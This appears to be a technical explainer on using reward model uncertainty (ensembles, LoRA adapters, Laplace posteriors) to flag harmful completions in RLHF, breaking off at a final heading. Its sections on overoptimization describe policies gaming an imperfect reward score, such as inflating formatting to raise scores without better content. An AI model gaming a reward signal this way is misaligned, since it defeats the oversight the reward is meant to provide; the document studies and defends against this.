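# Reward Model Uncertainty as a Signal for Harmful Completions

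## Reward models, their errors and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a completion, the text a language model returns to that prompt, and outputs a number representing how much people would like the completion. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for making language models helpful and safe, because they cannot pay people to judge every completion during training. A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgments, so some of its scores are wrong. Researchers have built several ways to estimate how far off a score might be, and they use these estimates to discount high scores that rest on little evidence. Whether the estimates also identify harmful completions depends on how reward models learn and where they fail.

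### Training on comparisons

Most people can say which of two answers is better more easily than they can give either one a mark. Developers therefore show annotators a prompt x with two completions and record the one they chose, y⁺, and the one they rejected, y⁻. They then take a language model, swap the layer that predicts the next word for a layer that produces one number, and train the result on the recorded choices. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common training objective still rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices:

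P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′, and r is the score. If two completions have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. A completion that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

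*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are never circular, one number captures everything that matters about a completion, only the difference between two scores affects the choice, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who the annotator was. Real preferences violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison, and that annotators also differ from one another. Developers mostly know this and use the formula anyway. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, describes the formula as a smooth surrogate for preferences that are partly circular.

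A reward model's scores have no fixed zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2 does not mean "acceptable". If an annotator has to choose between two dangerous answers, training still raises the score of the less bad one relative to the other.

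The second concerns coverage. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that when the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, with each pair of completions weighted by how often such a pair appears in the data. A rare kind of harm therefore gets almost no weight. The data don't directly constrain the scores for pairs that never appear, so the network has to extrapolate. The pairs that do appear can also be too easy to tell apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if every rejected completion is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about refusal or format and miss subtle untruths.

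### Two ways to use the score

The language model that developers train or sample from is the policy. The simpler way to improve its output is best-of-n sampling: draw n completions, score them all, return the one with the highest score. The weights of the policy stay as they were, but the distribution of what users see has moved. Researchers measure the move with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between a completion's probability under the new distribution and under the old one. For best-of-n the usual formula is

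KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers treat this as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However large n becomes, the true divergence never passes log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every single completion is very improbable, as most long texts are. It is loose for a prompt that draws the same high-scoring stock refusal half the time.

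The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring completions become more likely. Developers nearly always add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting policy π₀, and maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the size of the charge. The problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each completion's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The solution also shows how a scoring error spreads. With β = 0.5, a completion that gets two points too many becomes about 55 times more likely, relative to the others, than it should be. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in total. It does not correct the score, and Eisenstein and colleagues make the further point that developers want the policy to move where the reward model is right.

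### Overoptimization

Optimizing a policy hard enough against an imperfect score leads to overoptimization, the stage where the score keeps rising while quality falls. Measuring it takes far more human labels than most researchers can afford, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, October 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This model's score, the gold reward, represented true quality. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose score was the proxy reward. They then optimized a policy from the GPT-3 family against the proxy reward and tracked the gold reward.

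The gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are fitted constants and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. The researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both made the fall smaller. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold reward reached at any given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

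They offered two mechanisms, the first of which is noise. If a proxy score is true quality plus random error, picking the highest score selects partly for error, and when the error varies as much as the quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. Such simple noise slows the rise in gold reward but doesn't make it fall. They attributed the fall to completions unlike anything in the training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds. An estimate of uncertainty should help with this second mechanism, because the reward model has little evidence about the text it is scoring.

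*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. By this formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by about 40 percent. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root, but they distinguish much less clearly between the square root of log M and log M itself, with fits of 0.992 and 0.990 for the smallest proxy. Under either formula, collecting more comparisons will not eliminate the errors soon.

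Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy and gold setup measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. If the gold model fails to detect some kind of harm, it will score completions containing that harm as if they were good.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves, and it stays however many labels there are. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates, gives the standard way to split them. Let Y be the label of a comparison (1 if the annotator picks the first completion, 0 if not) and θ the weights of the reward model:

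Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var(Y | θ))

The first term is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the predicted probability varies across weights that are plausible given the data. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if we knew the right weights.

A near-tie between two scores does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. For example, two comparisons can both have an average prediction of 50 percent. If every plausible set of weights gives 50 percent, the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.25. If half of the plausible sets give 95 percent and the other half give 5 percent, the total is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of it is epistemic.

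An example of a harmful answer with epistemic uncertainty is a friendly, well-organized paragraph telling a user that two prescription drugs are safe together when the combination is dangerous. Any pharmacist would reject this answer, but the comparison data contain hardly any questions about drug interactions. Some plausible reward model weights therefore give it a high score for its tone, while others give it a low score for its content. A few hundred comparisons labelled by pharmacists would resolve the uncertainty.

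Disagreement over how to rate chatbot replies about mental health is a real example of aleatoric uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 percent. Experts also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight factors after a joint calibration session, and their agreement was poor on all eight. They differed more over replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than over replies about attention deficit disorder (an average deviation of 0.60 points against 0.46 on a five-point scale). On whether a reply respected the limits of an AI system, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they did not remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional.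 Another psychiatrist thought it was enough for the reply to suggest professional help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger pool of raters would not remove such a split. Three psychiatrists are a small sample for a claim about the whole profession, but the interviews support the conclusion, since each psychiatrist could explain a consistent standard. Someone who knew which psychiatrist was rating could predict much of the disagreement, so strictly speaking it is not random either, but a reward model trained without annotator identities treats it as noise.

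*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three sources of label variation: differences in values, vague safety rules, and annotators misreading the task. The last two are easier to fix. Clearer rules and better training would help with them, but collecting more labels of the same kind would not.

Ensembles, which compare the scores of several reward models, aim to measure epistemic uncertainty, as do the other common methods. If a reward model is trained on enough ratings from psychiatrists who disagree, all plausible weights may give the same middling score to a reply that one of the psychiatrists considers dangerous. Epistemic uncertainty is then low, so these methods may not flag the reply.

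### Four cases

Uncertainty about a reward concerns the score's error, which is the difference between the score the reward model gives and the score it should give. Harm is a property of the completion. A poem in a rare dialect can be harmless but have a very uncertain score, while instructions for poisoning someone can have a low score that is exactly right. Completions can therefore be harmful or harmless, with a certain or uncertain score, and the usefulness of an uncertainty flag depends on how they divide among these four cases.

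| | Uncertain score | Confident score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful completion | The flag catches it | The flag misses it |
| Harmless completion | False alarm | Passes, correctly |

Here "confident" means only that the uncertainty estimate is below some threshold. RewardUQ uses a similar table, but its rows show whether the reward model ranked two completions correctly, and a ranking can be correct and confident even when both completions are harmful.

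As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy produces 10,000 completions, 100 of them harmful, and the uncertainty threshold flags a fifth of the harmless ones. If harm and uncertainty are unrelated, the flag also catches a fifth of the harmful ones. It then catches 20, misses 80 and raises 1,980 false alarms, which is no better than flagging completions at random. If instead 80 of the 100 harmful completions have uncertain scores, the flag catches those 80 but still raises 1,980 false alarms. Fewer than 4 percent of flagged completions are then harmful, which may be tolerable if the next step is a second check that takes little effort. The flag is useful only when most harmful completions have uncertain scores and harmless ones have them far less often.

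The harmful completions that an uncertainty signal misses are most dangerous when they score high. If the reward model confidently gives a harmful completion a low score, best-of-n will usually discard it and reinforcement learning will make it rarer. But when the score is high and the uncertainty is low, a penalty proportional to uncertainty barely lowers the score, so optimization favors the completion. Suppose one sample in a thousand is of this kind and outscores everything else. Best-of-16 returns such a completion about 1.6 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent.

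There is reason to think that several reward models can all give a harmful completion a high score. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) show a long, unresponsive reply that every reward model in their ensemble scored positively, though that reply was bad rather than harmful. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models trained on 1,000 synthetic pairs of advice can score harmful answers above harmless ones, and can do the same on general questions outside the training topics. Several reward models trained on the same bad data would probably agree on the wrong answer. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges used as the reward in training, found a blind spot that the judges share and recommends audits that do not depend on the judges.

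## Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models

Ensemble disagreement is the spread of the scores that an ensemble's members give one completion. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the predominant way to estimate reward uncertainty. The members should give similar scores where the comparison data determine the score and different scores where they don't. Whether this happens depends on what makes the members different from one another, which depends largely on how much compute the developer has.

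### From five scores to one spread

In 2023, Coste and colleagues introduced the recipe that later studies still use as a baseline. They used 10,000 examples to teach a small pretrained language model to follow instructions, then trained it as a reward model for five passes over comparisons covering 46,000 prompts. They ran this last stage five times to get five reward models, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the comparisons.

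To score a completion y for a prompt x, all K members read it, and the scores r₁ to r_K give a mean and a standard deviation:

r̄(x, y) = (1/K) Σ r_k(x, y)

u(x, y) = √[ (1/(K − 1)) Σ (r_k(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² ]

Some papers divide by K instead of K − 1, which makes u about 11 percent smaller for five members. Suppose the five members give one completion scores of 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.1, and another 3.0, −0.5, 2.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Both sets of scores average 1.1, but their standard deviations are 0.27 and 1.52, so the second average is much less reliable.

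Five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. If members' scores follow a normal distribution and five of them have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.6 to 2.9. With three members, it runs from 0.5 to 6.3. Small ensembles can therefore detect large disagreements but can't reliably rank completions with similar levels of disagreement. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain from a fourth member and usually little from a fifth, but they measured the gold reward of the resulting policy, which can level off long before the estimate of the spread becomes precise.

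### Why raw scores cannot be compared

Since a reward model's scores have no fixed zero, each ensemble member's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant. Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out that this makes statistics such as the median or minimum across the ensemble meaningless.

Suppose member A scores three completions 0, 1 and 2, and member B scores them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the completions identically and predict the same preference probabilities, but the standard deviation of their scores is 2.12 for every completion. A flag based on the spread would mark every completion to this prompt, harmful or not. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble would always return A's score, so B's scores would have no effect.

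The offset can also hide real disagreement. Say B rates a fourth completion one point lower than A does once the offset of 3 is subtracted. The raw gap on that completion is 2, compared with 3 on all the others, so the only completion the members actually disagree about has the smallest spread.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a centring term to the training loss:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

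where η is a small positive number. The first part depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum, so training can move the sum to zero without disturbing the difference. A pair that A scores 2 and 0 and B scores 5 and 3 moves to about 1 and −1 in both members. *RewardUQ* applies the same term to each member and warns that developers often leave it out, which can inflate the standard deviations. Models that learn from labels on single completions, such as toxicity ratings, have no free constant and don't need the correction.

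Centring acts only on the training prompts, so ensemble members may still diverge on prompts unlike them. The centred score also does not measure safety, because the scores of two dangerous completions are centred on zero like those of any other pair.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) shows ten reward models giving widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. If the scores were not centred, constant offsets between the models could produce this spread on their own. The same caution applies to any report of disagreement on a single completion. The spread in the score difference between two answers to the same prompt would be more informative, because the constants cancel.

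### What makes the members differ

Changing the seed is the simplest source of variety, and with full-sized models it takes K times as much compute as one reward model at every stage. Bootstrapping takes the same amount of compute and adds a second source of variety by training each member on its own random resample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37 percent of them. If only one comparison in the dataset concerns a certain drug interaction, about a third of the members aren't trained on it, and their scores for completions about that interaction may differ from the other members' scores. Bootstrapping also makes each member less accurate, because reward models trained on less data do worse. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data for this reason.

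An ensemble takes much less compute if its members share one network and each has only its own output layer, or head. The network turns the completion into a list of numbers once, and every head computes a score from it. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three such heads with three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Policies trained with either ensemble reached similar gold rewards. The heads prevented overoptimization after one pass through the comparisons, while the separate models needed three. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because, they write, earlier work had found no gain from four or five, although Coste and colleagues reported a visible gap between three and four.

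If reward heads share a network that turns a safe answer about two drugs and a dangerous one into nearly the same list of numbers, every head gives the two answers nearly the same score, and the spread between heads stays small even though one answer is dangerous. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares ensembles that predict a robot's motion, some with a shared network and some with fully independent members, on the same test trajectories. The shared-network ensembles had a meaningfully smaller spread relative to their errors. The test covered only four independent trajectories and no reward models, but the same mechanism applies to reward models.

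It also matters whether the shared network is trained. Ahmed and colleagues trained it along with the heads. Banerjee and colleagues kept theirs fixed and trained ten linear heads, with 20,480 parameters in total, on a network of about two billion parameters. On fixed features the training loss of a linear head is convex, so it has no separate minima where different seeds could settle. Longer training therefore makes the heads converge wherever the data constrain them, and some of their early disagreement reflects only unfinished training. *RewardUQ* uses small multi-layer heads and adds a penalty that pulls each one toward its own random starting weights. Plentiful comparisons can outweigh this penalty, but the heads continue to disagree in regions without data, which is how an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should behave.

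Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a middle option between separate heads and full copies of the model. It freezes a weight matrix W of the pretrained network and learns a correction BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Each ensemble member has its own set of corrections, called an adapter, so members can differ in how they represent a completion as well as in how they score it.

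The most expensive option is to pretrain a separate language model for every ensemble member. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained models with five different seeds at each of three sizes and released all 15, since few research groups could afford to do the same.

An ensemble of K members has the following resource requirements, where N, h and a are the numbers of parameters in the network, a head and an adapter, respectively. The parameter counts for separate models, linear heads and adapters follow *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

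| Source of variety | Parameters to load | Passes per completion | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, or seed and bootstrapped data | K(N + h) | K | K full runs |
| Heads on a shared network | N + Kh | 1 | One run |
| LoRA adapters | N + K(h + a) | K | K light runs |
| Separate pretraining | K(N + h) | K | K pretraining runs and K full runs |

A network of 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so five copies take about 70. Five LoRA adapters sharing one copy add less than a gigabyte to the original 14. Adapters save much less time than memory, because each one changes the computation inside the network, so each ensemble member has to process the completion separately. For this reason, *RewardUQ* tested LoRA ensembles only up to 4 billion parameters.

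### What LoRA ensembles achieve

Adapters that start from the same network tend to end up alike. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly for this reason, and added a training term that rewards differences between the adapters. They stack the members' A matrices vertically and maximize the ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (its overall size). With two members whose A matrices are single rows of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

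Their five-member ensemble had 1.25 percent as many trainable parameters as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has in total. On a dataset of human helpfulness preferences, one fully trained reward model ranked 68.5 percent of test comparisons correctly, compared with 71.0 percent for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0 percent for the diversified one. On a summarization task with a model of about 330 million parameters, the three scored 69.4, 69.7 and 69.7 percent, so the diversity term did not improve accuracy there.

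Zhai and colleagues also report calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and present the drop from 0.515 to 0.485 on Llama 2 as better uncertainty estimation. These numbers are hard to interpret, since even a model that ranked 70 percent of pairs correctly but always assigned 50 percent confidence would have an error of only 0.2. The researchers first rescaled the scores so that the largest difference in the test set corresponded to 99 percent confidence, so the results aren't comparable with ordinary calibration errors, such as the values below 0.1 in *RewardUQ*.

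The training loss applies to the average of the five scores, not to each member's score, so one member can score a completion two points too high and another two points too low without increasing this loss. Unlike the per-prompt constant, these shifts can differ between completions to the same prompt. Zhai and colleagues subtract the average uncertainty seen so far from each new value, but one number for all prompts can't remove either kind of shift. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from the training method and the strength of the diversity term rather than from a lack of data.

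Zhang and colleagues found that LoRA alone worked badly because the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore first trained the whole network with three heads on one set of comparisons, then trained adapters and heads on another. They judged the policies by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of an older model. In best-of-n sampling with 50 to 200 completions, a LoRA ensemble with three members did as well as three separate models, and both beat three heads on a shared network. LoRA did best in reinforcement learning.

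On a second benchmark of two-turn conversations, the scores after reinforcement learning were 4.35 for LoRA, 4.20 for shared heads and 4.16 for separate models, with stated errors of 0.10 to 0.14. The gap of 0.19 between LoRA and separate models is about one standard error of the difference, too small to show that either method is better. The score for separate models is also puzzling, because Zhang and colleagues write that they didn't have enough memory to run reinforcement learning with separate models. The LoRA members also trained on simulated comparisons first and then on human ones, which may account for part of their lead.

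These 2024 results show that ensembles that need less compute can guide a policy about as well as those that need more. They provide little evidence on whether the ensemble's scores spread more widely where the reward is wrong, because Zhang and colleagues optimized the mean score in their main experiments. *RewardUQ* examined the uncertainty estimates in 2026 and found that neither heads nor LoRA was consistently better, and that the choice of starting model mattered more.

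### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

A developer who wants the accuracy of an ensemble but the inference compute of one model can average the members' weights. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from one pretrained network, varying the data order, the learning rate and other settings, then averaged each weight across the models. The result is a single reward model, with one set of parameters to load and one pass per completion, though training still takes K runs.

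Averaging the members' weights works when all members start from the same pretraining, even though neural networks are not linear. The shared pretraining keeps them close enough that a model made from a weighted average of two members' weights is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. Members with different architectures or separate pretraining can't be averaged this way.

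On a summarization task, a policy trained against a reward model made by averaging the weights of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model 79.4 percent of the time, according to an AI judge. It also beat policies trained on the averaged scores of an ensemble, though that ensemble had only two members because of computing limits.

Weight averaging discards the disagreement among members because it leaves one model, which gives only one score. *WARM* illustrates the loss with a simplified model. If a training run learns to use some feature of the text with probability p, averaging the scores of many members gives that feature influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights gives it influence proportional to p². A feature that 90 percent of runs learn keeps most of its influence (0.81 instead of 0.9), while one that 20 percent learn loses most of it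 (0.04 instead of 0.2). Ramé and colleagues count this as a benefit, since models often use the rarely learned features to memorize mislabelled comparisons. But these features also make an ensemble disagree, because some members use them and others don't. To get both the benefit of weight averaging and a measure of disagreement, developers can keep the separate models and score a sample of completions with each of them, which takes the full ensemble's compute for that sample.

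A more recent comparison also favours merging. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of one network into eight "experts", trained them together and merged them back into one reward model. With a base model of 1.1 billion parameters and four or six experts active at a time during training, the merged model generally led to higher gold rewards than a four-seed ensemble or a weight average of three models. The accuracy figures are less convincing. On 500 helpfulness comparisons, the best merged model reached 57.6 percent and the ensembles about 55 percent, with a sampling error of around 2 points. The single reward model scored 44.6 percent, which is worse than chance. The merged model doesn't provide an uncertainty estimate either.

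### Why optimization raises disagreement

Reward models that agree on held-out comparisons come to disagree about the outputs of a policy that has been optimized against one of them. A toy example shows why. Suppose a completion has two features: a, how correct it is, and b, how many headings it uses beyond the usual number. Member k computes

r_k = a + c_k · b

In the comparison data, correctness varies but b, the number of headings, stays near zero. All members therefore learn the same weight for a, but the data doesn't determine c_k, the weight member k gives to b. Suppose the five values of c_k are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, which have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. At b = 0.1, the members' scores differ by only a few hundredths of a point, too little to notice. But a policy that maximizes the mean score will add headings, because each one gains it 0.2 points. At b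 = 10, the mean reward has risen by 2 points with no change in correctness, and the standard deviation is 2.5. If all five members had c = 0.2, the mean reward would rise just as much, but the members wouldn't disagree.

Pretraining largely determines which features a reward model can use and how it extends them to unfamiliar text. Ensemble members that share the same pretraining therefore tend to have similar values of c. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models with different pretraining disagreed more on optimized outputs.

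In 2023, Coste and colleagues measured how disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, using reward models of 44 million parameters. When the policy optimized the ensemble's mean score, the variance between members almost tripled over the course of training. When they deliberately flipped a quarter of the training labels, the variance started much higher and still grew about 2.5 times. The higher starting point makes sense because noisy comparisons carry less information and leave more weights plausible. But it means disagreement depends on label quality as well as on how unusual a completion is.

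It also matters when the spread grows during training. In the summarization experiment of Zhai and colleagues, the spread of an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose sharply as the KL divergence from the starting policy went from 0 to 50. After that, it could hardly distinguish good outputs from those of overoptimized policies, most of which lay between 50 and 100. The spread of the diversified ensemble rose more gradually across the whole range. Because the spread changes during training, a threshold for flagging completions has to be reset as training proceeds. A threshold chosen on the starting policy's outputs will flag more and more of the optimized policy's outputs, including harmless answers that are unusual only because their format is new.

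## Posterior and dropout uncertainty from one reward model

A developer who has trained only one reward model can still estimate how uncertain its scores are. One way is to estimate how far the trained weights could move without making the annotators' recorded choices much less probable, and how much that would change a completion's score. If the score would barely change, the annotators' comparisons determine it well. The Laplace approximation calculates this from the shape of the training loss. Monte Carlo dropout instead scores the completion many times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the scores vary. This variation depends much less on what the comparisons cover.

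### The Laplace approximation

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gives a short derivation for reward models. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) adds the steps from uncertain weights to an uncertain output.

1. Train the reward model with a small charge for large weights, so that training minimizes L(θ) = Σ −log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖². If we assume, before seeing any data, that each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, then L is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. The number λ is the prior precision, and θ̂ is the set of weights where training ends.
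2. Measure the curvature of L at θ̂. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. The slope is zero at a minimum, so nearby L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂).
3. Turn the curvature into a posterior. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so θ has mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. Where the loss rises steeply, the weights can't move far and the Gaussian is narrow.
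4. Replace the reward model with a straight-line approximation around θ̂: r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂), where g is the gradient of this completion's score with respect to the weights.
5. Read off the uncertainty. A linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so the score has mean r_θ̂(x, y) and variance gᵀH⁻¹g.

With a single weight and a curvature of 100, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a completion's score changes by 3 points for each unit change in that weight, the standard deviation of the score is 0.3.

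Developers can apply the Laplace approximation to a finished reward model without retraining it or changing its score. However, the Gaussian describes only weights near one minimum of the loss. Quite different weights might fit the comparisons equally well but give the completion another score. An ensemble member trained from another seed could end up with such weights, but the Laplace approximation does not account for them.

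### Which weights get a posterior

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so for a network of 7 billion weights it has 49 quintillion entries. Yang and colleagues (2023) restrict the posterior to the LoRA weights, but there are still about 6 million of them at rank 8, and their full Hessian would take some 72 terabytes at 16 bits per entry. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, therefore ignores correlations between layers. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. Laplace-LoRA added 1 to 5 percent to the memory needed for fine-tuning and about 10 percent to the time, even with the calculation repeated ten times. Also ignoring correlations within layers did not bring consistent improvements.

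The other option is to fit a posterior only to the last layer, which turns the network's features into a score. Cercola and colleagues do this for a head with about 512 weights, whose exact Hessian has only 262,144 entries. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) points out that computing the variance then takes one pass through the network and one matrix-vector product. With 4,096 features, that product takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter network needs for a single token. By contrast, Laplace-LoRA needs a gradient with respect to all the LoRA weights for every completion it scores.

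A last-layer posterior takes less compute than one over all LoRA weights, but it can be less well calibrated. In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice science questions. On held-out questions of the same kind, the calibration error was 16.1 percentage points for the ordinary model, 15.8 with a last-layer posterior and 6.4 with a posterior over all LoRA weights. On health questions from a different source, the errors were 34.2, 33.5 and 17.9. The last-layer posterior did much better when they tuned the prior on validation data, and in 2026 *RewardUQ* found it competitive in reward models, as described below.

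A method can have low calibration error without distinguishing familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling divides all of the model's raw outputs by one constant, which can correct general overconfidence but contains no information about which answers are unreliable. Yet in the same 2023 experiments, it reduced the calibration error on a set of harder science questions from 26.1 to 4.6, while Laplace-LoRA reached 7.5.

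Cercola and colleagues tested the uncertainty more directly by using it to choose which pairs of completions to have labelled. With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model ranked 59.6 percent of test pairs correctly when the leading completion was paired with the most uncertain opponent, against 56.1 percent when pairs were chosen at random. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 58.7 and 54.9 percent, but picking opponents by predicted score did best, at 63.5 percent. The labels came from another reward model, not from people.

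### A linear head worked by hand

When only a linear head has a posterior, the score is r = θᵀz, where z is the list of features that the network produces for a completion. The gradient of the score is then z itself, and *RewardUQ* gives the uncertainty as

u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

Here I is the identity matrix and w = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. *RewardUQ* in effect sets every weight w to 1, because this makes H easier to update when new comparisons arrive.

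Suppose the network has two features: how friendly a completion's tone is, and whether it claims that two drugs are safe together. Annotators have made 99 comparisons. In each one, the two completions differ by 1 in tone and make the same drug claim or none, so z⁺ − z⁻ = (1, 0). With λ = 1 and no weights,

H = diag(99 + 1, 0 + 1) = diag(100, 1) and H⁻¹ = diag(0.01, 1)

A completion with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √0.01 = 0.1, and one with (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.0. The second is correctly higher, because the comparisons test tone 99 times and never test drug claims.

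But the estimate depends on what the features capture. For example, a friendly paragraph might recommend a dangerous combination of drugs. If the network's features capture its tone but not its claim, the feature vector is (1, 0) and the uncertainty is 0.1, the same as for a harmless friendly answer. If they capture the claim weakly, the vector is (1, 0.1) and the uncertainty is still only 0.14. A harmful completion therefore gets low uncertainty if its features resemble the training data, however dangerous its content.

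The formula measures how thoroughly the comparisons test a feature, so it also cannot detect wrong labels. If annotators had made the opposite choice in all 99 comparisons, training would reverse the sign of θ̂, but H would be the same. Restoring the p(1 − p) weights would not help, because they have the same value for p and 1 − p.

Leaving out the weights also makes well-tested features look more certain than they should. When the reward model predicts each of the 99 choices with 95 percent probability, w is 0.0475, and the uncertainty for (1, 0) is 0.42 with the weights and 0.1 without them.

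The uncertainty for an untested feature comes entirely from the prior. With λ = 4, the completion with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.5, while the one with (1, 0) stays at about 0.1. *RewardUQ* searched values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1, and the best values for different starting models covered the whole range. For a single untested feature of size 1, that range gives uncertainties from 32 down to 3. A threshold for flagging completions is therefore meaningful only for a given prior.

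LoRA makes the prior harder to choose because it multiplies two uncertain matrices. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) show that if each entry of the two matrices has standard deviation s and the rank is r, each entry of their product has variance r · s⁴, so doubling s multiplies the variance by 16. Before fine-tuning, they estimate a suitable s from how the pretrained model's errors on different examples vary together. On RoBERTa-large, this gave better calibration than choosing the prior from the fine-tuned model's training data, as Yang and colleagues did for Laplace-LoRA. They did not test reward models.

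### Uncertainty about a difference

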